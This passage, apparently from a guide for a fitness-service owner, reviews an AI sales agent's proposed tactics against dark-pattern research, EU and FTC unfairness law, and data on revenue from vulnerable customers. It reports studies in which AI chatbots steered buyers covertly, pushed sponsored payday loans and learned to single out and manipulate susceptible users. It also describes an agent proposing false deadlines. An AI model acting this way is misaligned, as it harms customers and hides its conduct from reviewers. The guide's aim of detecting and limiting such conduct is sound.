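Repeated asking can also be pressure when every message is true and polite. A pop-up that offers a training plan once is an advertisement, but showing it on every visit relies on people giving in. Software can store a refusal, so the owner can require that a single "no" stops the offer for six months.

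### Pressure in person and by phone

People can close a web page more easily than they can get a salesperson to leave their home. A seller at the door or on the phone sets the pace, answers each objection and benefits from the customer's reluctance to be rude. The customer also can't easily compare prices during the conversation.

Many countries require a cooling-off period, during which buyers can cancel without giving a reason. A European directive of 1985 gave people at least seven days to withdraw from doorstep sales, because the visit took them by surprise and they had no chance to compare the offer with others. EU law now gives 14 days for most purchases made online, by phone or at home. In the United States, an FTC rule gives three business days for many sales made at home or at temporary premises such as hotel rooms, but it doesn't cover sales made entirely online or by phone.

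A cooling-off period lets customers reconsider a purchase without the seller present. It also makes pressure less profitable, because some of the sales will be refunded. But customers have to act to use it, so it does little for people who forget to cancel, as many subscribers do.

A sales chat on a website resembles a doorstep sales visit in some ways, because the agent can respond to objections and keep the conversation going.

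### How much pressure raises acceptance

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how far on-screen pressure makes people accept something they never asked for. After a privacy survey, they told 1,963 American adults that a partner company would enrol them in a data protection plan that was free at first and then charged monthly. The participants thought the offer was real.

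One group chose between accepting and declining. A second group saw mild dark patterns, with buttons that read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone in this group who still wanted to decline had to select a statement saying that they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, and those who tried to decline had to sit through timed pages about identity theft and then answer a confusing final question.

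With a plain choice, 11.3% of participants accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% under mild dark patterns and 41.9% under aggressive ones. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. A higher monthly price didn't noticeably reduce acceptance. The aggressive version angered people but the mild one did not, so a firm that waits for complaints could fail to notice a design that more than doubles its sales.

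In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual tricks. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and claims that other people had accepted the offer worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now did not raise acceptance. The owner therefore has a commercial reason to doubt tactic C, though visitors who came to a fitness site looking for a deal may respond to a deadline more than people interrupted in a survey.

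### When a chatbot does the selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied sales pressure in conversation rather than through buttons. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to receive after the study. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", but participants in most groups didn't know this. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

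| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed them first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with an AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with an AI told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

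People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, so the increase came from the instruction to persuade. The five models had similar effects.

The accuracy column shows how many of the books that participants named as promoted really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero, and these people account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of participants who talked to the openly persuasive AI reported any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

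The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, a difference that could be due to chance. A firm therefore can't assume that disclosure makes persuasion harmless. Telling the AI to hide its intent cut its advantage over the search page by about half, from 38.8 to 18.3 percentage points.

### Did the shoppers lose anything?

Salvi and colleagues then offered each participant $1 in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, participants could choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance.

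Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by choices the AI had persuaded them to make. That holds for those who had kept their book, about six in seven of whom kept it again. But most participants had preferred the dollar from the start, which is weak evidence of how much they wanted any of the books.

One can reasonably argue that the chatbots did no harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and people who had talked to the chatbots rated the experience more highly than those who had searched. But the chatbot users weren't more confident that their book suited them, or more likely to expect to read it. Some also valued their choice less once they knew how they had come to make it.

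A real shop doesn't choose which products to sponsor at random. It promotes whatever earns it the most, which may be a more expensive or worse product, and the customer bears the loss. The experiment shows that an AI can redirect a large share of purchases, and the harm depends on which products it promotes. If the fitness service's agent can move people between extras this easily, the owner has to check that it recommends ones they can use.

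### When the adviser earns a commission

Researchers at the University of Washington and Princeton tested what chatbots do when their operator's advertising income conflicts with the user's interest. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that in most cases the models steered users towards sponsored products over cheaper identical ones, even when the sponsored product cost twice as much. The models also failed to disclose paid placements and recommended sponsored payday loans, which are small, very expensive loans usually due on the borrower's next payday. The harm is clearer here than with the e-books, since people can lose far more money on a bad loan than on a dull novel.

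Lindsay Owens and Nia Law of the Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, want AI agents to owe their users the duty of loyalty that a human broker owes a client. They cite Walmart's statement that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. The difference doesn't prove that Sparky caused the extra spending, because people planning a large shop may be more likely to use it.

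The fitness service's agent works openly for the seller, so a duty of loyalty to customers would not suit it well. But if the service calls the agent a "coach", customers may mistake a sales message for professional advice.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure steering by online travel agencies, which earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. One language model is told that it sells for a margin and writes a recommendation. A second model plays the traveller and rates the message for fit, trust, risk and urgency, and a fixed formula turns those ratings into a decision to accept or decline. The same simulated traveller then judges the same trip from a plain factual description, and steering is measured as the difference in acceptance between the two.

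In 143 such pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, or 11 trips, when the traveller was a Qwen model. With a Llama model the increase was 3.50 points, and Liu could rule out chance only after extending the test to 270 pairs. All the travellers were simulated. Liu also chose trips that they were close to accepting or refusing, so the effect across all bookings would probably be smaller. The comparison text contained no sales language, so the gap could reflect ordinary enthusiasm as well as the influence of commission.

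An owner can still use the method to compare the agent's message with a factual one, see how many sales depend on the wording, and then examine those sales.

### What European law bans

The EU has had a general law on sales pressure, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, since 2005. Its annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Sellers may not falsely claim that an offer will last only a very short time in order to force an immediate decision. They may not ignore a request to leave a customer's home, keep making unwanted calls or sending unwanted emails, or tell customers that the seller's job depends on the sale.

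A practice missing from this blacklist is still unlawful if it misleads people, or pressures them through harassment, coercion or undue influence, in a way likely to change the average customer's decision. A broader clause bans other conduct that falls short of professional standards and distorts customers' choices. The European Commission calls the directive a "general safety net". It protects consumers before, during and after a sale, and binds sellers outside the EU who target people there.

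The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the directive but keep its substance. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the main reasons for the change are that the 2005 rules predate influencer marketing, personalisation and subscription-based digital services, and that the 27 member states have interpreted them differently. As a regulation, the new law would apply directly in every member state. Sibony and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it would also cover offline selling.

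The main new ban, in Article 10, covers online interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". A new part of the blacklist would name ten specific designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). They include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. The Commission could add designs without a new law, and Sibony and colleagues want the Commission to have the same power over the offline part of the list.

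The proposal would also:

- require services to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use;
- stop free trials from becoming paid plans unless the customer actively agrees;
- ban advertising that profiles minors or uses sensitive personal data;
- prohibit designs that undermine these rules, under a separate article on circumvention;
- restrict some features of games, including loot boxes.

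Its specific rules on AI agents cover agents that shop for consumers, and they aim to keep the buyer in control. An agent that sells for a firm would come under the general rules. These matter in chats, where the pressure may come from a single sentence that no list of screen designs mentions. The bans on misleading and aggressive practices, carried over from the directive, would apply to that sentence, as they already do now.

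In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate firms itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the maximum fine that national authorities can impose in coordinated cases would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states in the Council still have to negotiate the text and may change it. The draft would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a German collection of expert reactions, cites a timetable under which it would fully bind firms by 2030 at the latest. The 2005 directive applies until then.

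BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026). Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, welcomes the rule on free trials but warns that a seller could avoid it by charging one euro. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. For example, an off switch for compulsive features helps only people who find and use it. The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time.

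### Judging tactic C

The restarting timer is the easiest of the agent's four proposals to reject, because the EU blacklist has prohibited false deadlines since 2005. The owner doesn't need to wait for the Digital Fairness Act or weigh the benefits against the harm.

The gain is also doubtful, because the experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz gives some reason to expect none. An extra 500 sign-ups would bring in $24,000 in their first month. A fine could reach about $3.5 million under the proposed EU maximum, although a firm of this size is more likely to face a national authority than the Commission.

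The agent could run an honest countdown. The service might offer three months at $40 a month, all fees included, to everyone who joins by midnight on 31 January. The clock would show every visitor the same deadline, and the price would return to $48 afterwards. If the service repeated the offer on 2 February, the deadline would again be false in practice.

### Reviewing the agent's sales transcripts

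An owner who reads only complaints will miss most of the sales pressure, because few of the customers who talked to the e-book chatbots noticed that they were being steered. A monthly review should include a random sample of conversations, all the unusually long ones, and some in which the customer didn't buy.

1. Read the messages beside the prices and offers the customer saw. In the grocery bargaining experiments, the trained agents' words stayed polite while their offers became worse.
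2. Mark every claim about time, stock, popularity or results, and check it against the records for that day. One false claim is enough to stop the script that produced it.
3. Find the customer's first refusal, including soft ones such as "I'll think about it". Count the sales attempts after it. The number should be zero.
4. Mark any sentence that appeals to guilt, fear or the agent's own supposed feelings, then read the message without it. If the customer loses no useful information, remove the sentence from future chats.
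5. Write down what the customer asked for and what the agent recommended. If a cheaper option would have met the need, the agent should have mentioned it.
6. Check that the customer could tell that they were talking to an AI that sells for the service. A disclosure doesn't excuse a failure on any other point.
7. Replace a sample of sales messages with plain factual ones for a random group of visitors, and compare purchases, refunds and cancellations over the next 60 days. A script that sells more but brings more refunds probably works through pressure.
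8. Give the first reading to a different AI model if there are too many transcripts for people, but have a person read everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes.

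## Checking who the money comes from

Tactic D, pushing paid extras at customers who already overspend, could pass every check so far, because any harm depends on who buys. To investigate, an owner can measure revenue concentration, the share of revenue that comes from a small group of customers, and then check how many of that group are vulnerable. Customers are vulnerable if their circumstances, health, age or skills make harm from a sale more likely.

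### How to do the calculation

1. Add up what each customer spent over the past year, after refunds. A shorter period can hide part of the pattern, because it doesn't separate regular buyers from people who happened to buy that month. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, cite a Canadian online casino whose top fifth of players provided about 80% of revenue in any single month but 91.8% over a year.
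2. Rank the customers by spending and work out what share of revenue the top 1%, 5% and 10% provide.
3. Repeat this for each product, since a product that everyone buys can mask one that depends on a few people.
4. Choose customers at random from each group and read their records for signs of harm, such as failed payments, refund requests that mention money trouble, purchases they never opened, or bursts of buying in the middle of the night.
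5. Use the samples to estimate how much revenue comes from customers with such signs.

Suppose the fitness service's 100,000 subscribers spent $2.4 million last year on extras such as training plans and coaching calls. A reviewer reads the records of 100 customers from each group.

| Customers, ranked by spending on extras | Number | Revenue from extras | Average per customer | Signs of harm, per 100 sampled |
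|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,000 | $960,000 | $960 | 30 |
| Next 4% | 4,000 | $720,000 | $180 | 12 |
| Next 5% | 5,000 | $240,000 | $48 | 6 |
| Other 90% | 90,000 | $480,000 | about $5 | 4 |

The top 1% of customers provide 40% of the revenue from extras, the top 5% provide 70% and the top 10% provide 80%. About 4,680 customers (4.7%) show signs of harm. If they spend as much as others in their group, they pay about $408,000, or 17% of the revenue.

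The service's total revenue would not reveal this. With subscriptions included, the top 1% provide only about 2.6% of it.

If the agent has already run tactic D for a month, the owner should also check who paid the extra money. Suppose the top 1,000 customers spent $40,000 more than usual, and $24,000 of it came from the 300 or so who showed signs of harm. That 30% of the group provided 60% of the gain, so the tactic works mainly on them.

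### Why concentration alone proves nothing

Most firms depend on their best customers. Forrest and McHale cite research on 339 American companies in which the top fifth of customers provided an average of 67% of sales. The fitness service's biggest spender could be a keen triathlete, or a physiotherapist who buys training plans for clients.

Harm can also occur when revenue is not concentrated among a few customers. Forrest and McHale give the example of a gambling product on which 1,000 customers each spend £200 a week, which may be more than many of them can afford.

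A ranking by revenue also misses people who spend small amounts they can't spare. Clark, writing for the University of California, describes a study of legal online gambling in the United States that defined irresponsible gambling as spending a high proportion of income, such as 10%. Legalisation increased such gambling more among lower-income gamblers than among richer ones. In the invented table, 3,600 of the 4,680 customers with signs of harm are outside the top 10% by revenue, so a review of only the big spenders would miss them.

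### Gambling

The best evidence comes from gambling, because online operators record every bet. Forrest and McHale analysed 139,152 British accounts at seven large operators over the year to June 2019. Other researchers use a questionnaire to identify people with gambling problems, then estimate their share of spending. CT Mirror (2024) reports such estimates for Connecticut, and the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm* includes some for Finland.

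| Gamblers | Group | Share of revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, online accounts | Top 1% by amount staked | 37.4% |
| Britain, online accounts | Top 5% by amount staked | 66.9% |
| Britain, online accounts | Top 10% by amount staked | 79.0% |
| Connecticut, all legal gambling | The 1.8% of residents with gambling problems | 21.5% |
| Connecticut, sports betting | The same 1.8% | 51.0% |
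| Finland, all gambling | The 2.8% with gambling problems | 18.8% |
| Finland, all gambling | The 4.2% who spent most | About half |

Forrest and McHale ranked customers by how much they staked, although revenue depends on how much they lose. If they had ranked customers by losses, the top group's share could have exceeded 100%, because operators pay the winners out of the losers' money. Customers in the top 1% each staked more than £70,000 and typically lost a few thousand pounds. The half of customers who staked least provided 0.51% of revenue.

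The Connecticut and Finnish figures are less certain because they rely on surveys. When researchers compared the answers of 514 Australian online bettors with their account records, only 4.1% had reported their past month's result to within 10%.

Heavy spenders and people with gambling problems only partly overlap. In Finland, 29% of the highest spenders had a gambling problem. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, a study of Norwegian accounts, reports that these people and those at risk of a problem together made up a majority of the highest spenders. An operator would be wrong about many of its biggest customers if it assumed they were all in trouble, and about even more if it assumed they were all rich enthusiasts.

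More recent data show a similar concentration. Rose (2026), in *New Study*, summarises research by Mark Griffiths and Michael Auer on 926,086 online players in six countries, in which the top 20% of American players placed 95% of the money bet. In a University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) study of the bank records of more than 243,000 British gamblers, nearly a quarter had passed the loss thresholds tested, and this group accounted for about 92% of all spending. It included vulnerable people as well as others whose spending was more diversified. Only 2.4% of British adults scored as problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire in 2025, down from 2.7% a year earlier, according to SBC News (2026).

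Bank records also show how heavy gamblers fare outside the gambling site. In *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues used anonymous data on up to 6.5 million customers of Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank. In 2018 the top 1% of gamblers in their sample spent more than 58% of their income on gambling. After allowing for age, sex and income, the researchers found that people who put 10 percentage points more of their spending into gambling were about 50% more likely to take out a payday loan and about twice as likely to miss a mortgage payment.

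Gambling was also associated with a higher death rate. Among 44-year-old women, those who spent 30% of their outgoings on gambling had a five-year risk of death of 69 in 10,000, compared with 50 in 10,000 for those who didn't gamble. Muggleton and colleagues don't claim that gambling caused these differences. Illness or debt may lead people to gamble, or something else may cause both the gambling and the deaths. Either way, the pattern is a warning to firms deciding whom to target, because their heaviest spenders are more likely to be people already in difficulty.

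Customers can also change quickly. About 7% of the heaviest gamblers in mid-2015 hadn't gambled at all six months earlier, so a single review when a customer joins would miss them.

### Payday lending

A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that is usually due on the borrower's next payday. Lenders charge a fee for each loan, typically 15% of the amount borrowed, so they earn another fee when a customer can't repay and borrows again.

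The main evidence comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). CFPB (2014) defines a payday loan sequence as a first loan plus every later one taken out within 14 days of repaying the last. By this measure, borrowers renew four out of five payday loans, and roughly half of all loans belong to sequences of ten or more. The CFPB also found that borrowers renewed 22% of new loans at least six times. With a 15% fee on the first loan and on each renewal, these borrowers paid more in fees than they had borrowed (7 × 15% = 105%).

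The share of loans in long sequences is different from the share of borrowers who take them out. If nine people borrow once and a tenth person borrows 11 times, 55% of the loans come from 10% of the customers. In practice, borrowers repaid 48% of new loans with no more than one renewal. A lender could truthfully describe its typical new customer as someone who borrows briefly and repays, while most of its fees come from people who borrow repeatedly.

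Some borrowers stay in debt much longer than others. According to the CFPB, about 20% of loan sequences among borrowers paid monthly continued every month for ten months. These borrowers include elderly and disabled people living on benefits. Reg Report's *Consumers' use of payday, title, pawn loans* (2021) describes later survey data in which 52% of people who used a payday lender in the six months up to June 2019 did so again over the following 12 months. This shows that many people kept using payday lenders, but not that any one debt lasted a year.

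People who repeatedly take out payday loans may know what they are doing, even though repeat borrowing looks like a trap. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that payday borrowers largely foresee their repeat borrowing. If so, lenders aren't mainly profiting from people who expect to repay at once and are then surprised, and better disclosure wouldn't change much. Some also argue that limits on these loans push people towards worse options, such as missing the rent or going to an illegal lender. An expensive loan can be the best choice available to someone who needs to fix their car for work.

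However, people can know that they will borrow again next month, wish they wouldn't, and still be unable to avoid it. The finding weakens the case that repeat borrowers are deceived, but it doesn't settle whether a lender should send them more offers.

### Loot boxes

A loot box is an item in a video game that a player pays for without knowing what is inside. Buying one resembles a bet, although the prize is usually something to use in the game. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018), a large survey, players with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes.

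The same pattern appeared in a second survey of 1,172 players, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019). Players without gambling problems had spent an average of $11.14 on loot boxes in the past month, and problem gamblers had spent $38.24. Problem gamblers accounted for 18% of the players and about 35% of the spending. These percentages don't apply to players in general, because the survey had a much higher proportion of problem gamblers than the population does. The averages are also imprecise, since individual spending ranged from nothing to $2,300.

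The link between loot boxes and problem gambling could exist because loot boxes cause gambling problems, because they attract people who already have them, or because problem gamblers spend more on games of any kind. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* reports that problem gamblers spent significantly less in Heroes of the Storm after the game removed its loot boxes. That counts against the last explanation, because the game still sold other things, although the result was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test. The Digital Fairness Act, if it passes, would restrict loot boxes in the EU.

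The fitness service could create a similar product without meaning to. An agent looking for new extras to sell might suggest a "mystery reward" for $5, and the service's top spenders would soon be people who can't stop buying it.

### How an agent finds vulnerable people without being told to

An agent that chooses who receives an offer, and learns from sales, will favour customers who have accepted offers before. In the Lloyds data, people who gambled more were also more likely to spend money between 1am and 5am. An agent that learned to send offers to night-time buyers could therefore reach people in trouble more often than it would by chance, even if it recorded only purchase times, not health or debts.

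A language model can also detect such signs in what people write. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models on approval from simulated users, similar to a thumbs-up in a chat app. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to win approval. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

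The experiment used simulated users and rewarded approval instead of money, so it can't show how often a sales agent would do this. But a sales agent gets a similar signal, since a customer who gives in to pressure counts as a success.

This behaviour is easy to miss in the transcript review. If 2% of the fitness service's customers are susceptible and the agent manipulates every one of them, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of them. A typical sample would include two, which a reviewer could dismiss as accidents. The owner should take a separate sample of conversations with customers who show signs of harm, and compare the messages the agent sent them with those it sent everyone else.

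Williams and Carroll consider two remedies, further safety training and a second model that filters out bad replies, but they don't present either as dependable. The filter would face the same difficulty as a human reviewer if it judged each reply without knowing who received it.

Later work is less directly relevant to the finding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of finance, health and public policy. The experiments measured how often models used manipulative tactics and how much those tactics changed people's beliefs and behaviour, not whether training teaches a model to pick out susceptible users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that adapt to each user, but concedes that a model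 with information about a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could use it to persuade that person. It also warns that such a model could gradually shift what its users want towards whatever is commercially valuable.

### What the safeguards cost

Even if the fitness service's owner refuses tactic D, about 300 of its top 1,000 customers would still show signs of harm, and the agent would keep selling to them. UK financial firms have a specific duty to take care with vulnerable customers, but a fitness service has to decide for itself what to do.

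#### Spending limits

A limit protects people without anyone having to work out who is vulnerable. Germany caps deposits for online sports betting at €1,000 a month across all licensed sites. If the fitness service capped extras at $50 a month, it would lose at least $360,000 a year, or 15% of its revenue from extras, because its top 1,000 customers now average $80 a month. The cap would also restrict the roughly 700 of those customers who show no signs of harm. The largest British gambling operators had a similar loss. Their online revenue fell by about 16% after they withdrew from customers they considered high-risk, according to figures that Forrest and McHale cite from the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator.

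Voluntary limits cost less but are less effective. *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool* explains that few gamblers use the deposit limits operators are required to offer, partly because they think such tools are only for people with gambling problems.

Another option is a threshold that leads to a check instead of a refusal. The Gambling Commission is introducing credit checks on online gamblers in stages, over the industry's objections. The checks first apply to customers whose deposits minus withdrawals exceed £5,000 in 24 hours, or £2,500 for younger customers. According to Evans (2026), in *Gambling Commission confirms phased financial risk assessments launch*, the thresholds will later fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, and will be lower for people under 25. The charity worker Heffron (2026), in *Gambling financial risk assessments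 are good*, wants lower thresholds and help from banks, which can see what proportion of a person's income goes on gambling.

A lower threshold flags more people who aren't at risk of harm. Heirene and Newall (2026) tested a threshold of £150 in 30 days on the bank records of 424 gamblers. Over a year, two-thirds of those at risk of harm crossed it, as did nearly half of those at no risk. The best threshold was £39 if the priority was to prevent harm and about £717 if it was to leave people alone. The sample didn't represent all gamblers, so the exact amounts are provisional, but any firm that sets a threshold has to weigh the same two priorities.

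#### Contact bans

Under a contact ban, a firm stops promoting a product to certain people, who may still be able to buy it. Germany goes further for gambling. People on its national exclusion register can't gamble with licensed providers or receive gambling advertisements, usually for at least a year, according to *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany*. Staff and relatives can nominate someone for the register, and that person can respond before the provider decides. In Britain, the Gambling Commission has discouraged operators from giving their heaviest customers VIP status as an incentive, which is close to what tactic D would do.

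The 300 or so top customers with signs of harm spend about $288,000 a year on extras, and the fitness service would lose whatever part of that depends on promotion. It would also have to keep a list of people it believes are vulnerable. Such a list is sensitive and will include some people by mistake, and an agent with a sales goal could use it to choose whom to pressure. The software that sends the messages should hold the list, and the agent should be unable to read it.

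#### Keeping signs of vulnerability out of targeting

The owner can stop the agent from using data such as late-night activity, failed payments and mentions of illness to choose customers. Sales would fall somewhat, because the offers would reach fewer willing buyers. Removing the data protects customers only partly, because past spending can stand in for it, and tactic D selects customers by past spending. The owner still needs the data to check who is buying, so the practical arrangement is to hide it from the agent but let reviewers see it.

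#### Human review

People are better than a threshold at telling a triathlete from someone in trouble, but spending ten minutes on each of the top 1,000 customers would take a reviewer about 167 hours, or $5,000 at $30 an hour. Software can narrow the list first. Under the Gambling Commission's plans, fewer than 3% of accounts would need a check, according to Gaming Intelligence, and fewer than one in 1,000 would need a further step such as asking the customer for documents. A review can also feel intrusive, so the reviewer should start from records the service already holds and contact a customer only if something looks wrong.

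For tactic D, the owner could combine the cheaper options. The agent would be allowed to offer an extra to anyone who has just finished a training plan, regardless of past spending, but would send no promotions to customers on the protected list. Once a customer's extras reached $50 in a month, the checkout would show the total and the customer would have to confirm that they want to continue. A person would also review the top 1,000 accounts every three months, which would cost about $20,000 a year, less than 1% of the revenue from extras.

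## Applying the legal test of unfairness to a tactic

The checks on prices, cancellation, pressure and spending cover harms that regulators already know about. An agent may invent a tactic that none of them covers, so its owner also needs a general test. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair practices in American commerce, provides one. A practice is unfair if it causes customers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

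### Where the test comes from

Congress banned unfair methods of competition in 1914 and unfair practices towards consumers in 1938. It left "unfair" undefined because any list of bad practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. By 1964 the FTC was asking whether a practice injured consumers, violated public policy or was unethical. In the 1970s it relied on public policy to justify broad action against business. A 2003 speech published by the FTC calls this a misuse of its power that alarmed Congress. Some legal scholars dispute this account and say the businesses whose profits were at stake led the backlash.

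In 1980, after two senators asked what "unfair" meant, the FTC's commissioners signed a policy statement that made consumer injury the main test of unfairness. The FTC kept public policy mainly as supporting evidence. It stopped treating unethical conduct as a separate ground, because such conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. In 1994, Congress wrote the injury test into section 5(n) of the FTC Act, which allows public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the main reason for finding it.

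### Three cases

The Eleventh Circuit's *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988) concerned a pest control company that sold termite protection with a "lifetime" guarantee, which customers renewed each year for a fee fixed in the contract. In 1980 Orkin told about 207,000 of them that the fee would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater. Its president had first listed the pros and cons. The only pro was about $2.3 million in extra income. The cons were that some customers had heard the fee was fixed, that regulators might object, that employees might feel the company was breaking its word, and that customers might complain or sue. The list left out the money customers would lose, and an AI agent that counts only effects on revenue could easily write the same list.

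The Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (2010) concerned Qchex, a website that created and sent cheques for anyone who entered bank account details. Qchex did not properly check that the bank account belonged to the user. Over six years it froze more than 13,750 Qchex accounts for fraud. Cheques created through those accounts totalled over $402 million, more than half the value of all cheques drawn through the site.

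Amazon's app store offered children's games, labelled free, in which players could buy items such as a "boatload of doughnuts" with real money. Amazon billed the account holder, usually a parent, without informed consent. A federal judge found the company liable in April 2016 (Carrier Management, 2016). The ruling can no longer be appealed, according to the law firm Davis & Gilbert (2017).

### What counts as substantial injury

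Substantial injury usually means lost money. The FTC excludes trivial and speculative harm, but a small harm to many people can be enough. Orkin's higher fees brought in more than $7 million over four years, or roughly $50 from each of the about 143,000 customers who paid them. The court accepted that as substantial.

Refunds don't necessarily remove the injury. Amazon argued that it had refunded customers generously, but the judge replied that this confused complaints with the total harm. In extracts published by the FTC, he reasoned that many customers probably never knew they had bought anything, and that the time others spent seeking refunds was also an injury.

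A firm can also cause an injury that depends on what other people do. Qchex argued that its users had created the fraudulent cheques. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable because it had created and delivered the cheques itself and the fraud was predictable. By the same reasoning, the fitness service could not defend tactic B by saying that customers chose to leave the chat, because its own agent forecast that 2,000 of them would leave.

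### Whether customers could avoid it

Customers can avoid a harm beforehand if they have reason to expect it and a way to escape it. They can reduce it afterwards if they know how. Orkin's customers could do neither. Their contracts gave no indication that the fee could rise, and no evidence showed that a competitor would offer the same fixed fee.

Orkin reversed the increase for some 21,500 customers, but it didn't tell customers it would do this unless they complained. It instructed branch managers to ask anyone who cited an old pamphlet promising a fixed fee to read out the exact wording. If the wording matched, the manager should say the increase was a computer mistake. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the FTC that relief for people who complain does not make a harm avoidable for everyone else.

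The FTC concedes that people could in theory avoid almost any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product, but it doesn't expect them to take steps that are too expensive to be practical. The judge in the Amazon case rejected the argument that a reasonable parent would have spotted the risk, because most customers did not know about in-app purchases when Amazon introduced them.

### Benefits to customers or competition

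The FTC weighs a practice's harms against its benefits. For instance, a seller that leaves out technical data may make products harder to compare but charge less. Orkin's customers got nothing in return for the higher fee, because the service stayed the same.

A claimed benefit also needs evidence. In the Qchex case, a law professor testified for the FTC that large banks offered the same services more cheaply and securely. Qchex responded with a short statement from one of its executives, which the trial judge called "the epitome of uncorroborated and self-serving testimony". The Ninth Circuit agreed that the statement was not enough to contest the point.

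Amazon said customers liked buying quickly without a password. The judge answered that a firm could offer a smooth experience and still ask for consent. TechFreedom's *Court Decision Gives FTC Sweeping Discretion to Second-Guess Web Design* objects that such rulings let the FTC redesign websites and will make them harder to use. Extra confirmation screens do annoy people, but a parent loses only a few seconds approving a charge and can lose much more if they never see it.

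A tactic can be unfair even if the firm had good intentions. Orkin had relied on a law firm's advice that it could raise the fee, but the Eleventh Circuit held this irrelevant because the test concerns the injury to customers. Showing that an AI agent had assessed a tactic as helpful would therefore not be a defense for the firm using it.

### Deception and abuse

American law also bans deceptive practices. Under the FTC's policy statement (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that customers couldn't have avoided the harm. The Ninth Circuit established this in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace*, which involved a firm that mailed people cheques with important terms in small print on the back. The court also held that the overall impression can mislead even when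 the small print is true.

In consumer finance, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also prohibits "abusive" practices. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a customer's understanding of the terms, or if it takes unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the firm to act for them. Unlike the unfairness test, this standard does not require regulators to weigh the harm against the benefits. It would apply to the fitness service only if the service offered a financial product, such as loans to pay for training plans.

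### A check before the agent acts

An agent can apply the unfairness test by answering a series of questions about each new tactic. The first is whether the tactic is deceptive, because deception is unlawful even if customers could avoid the harm.

| Question | Evidence | When to stop or ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Could it mislead customers? | Every screen and message in the order customers see them, with the records behind each claim | Stop if yes |
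| 2. How many customers lose something, and how much? | Payment records and forecasts, counting people who never complain | Ask if the loss is unknown |
| 3. Can they easily avoid the loss? | What customers know in advance, and how many escape the loss in practice | Ask if some groups find it much harder than others |
| 4. What do customers gain? | Usage records and surveys that the agent can't edit, leaving out gains the firm could provide without the harm | Stop if an unavoidable loss is larger than the gain |
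| 5. Would another reasonable estimate change the answer? | The same calculation with the most and least favourable figures | Ask if yes |

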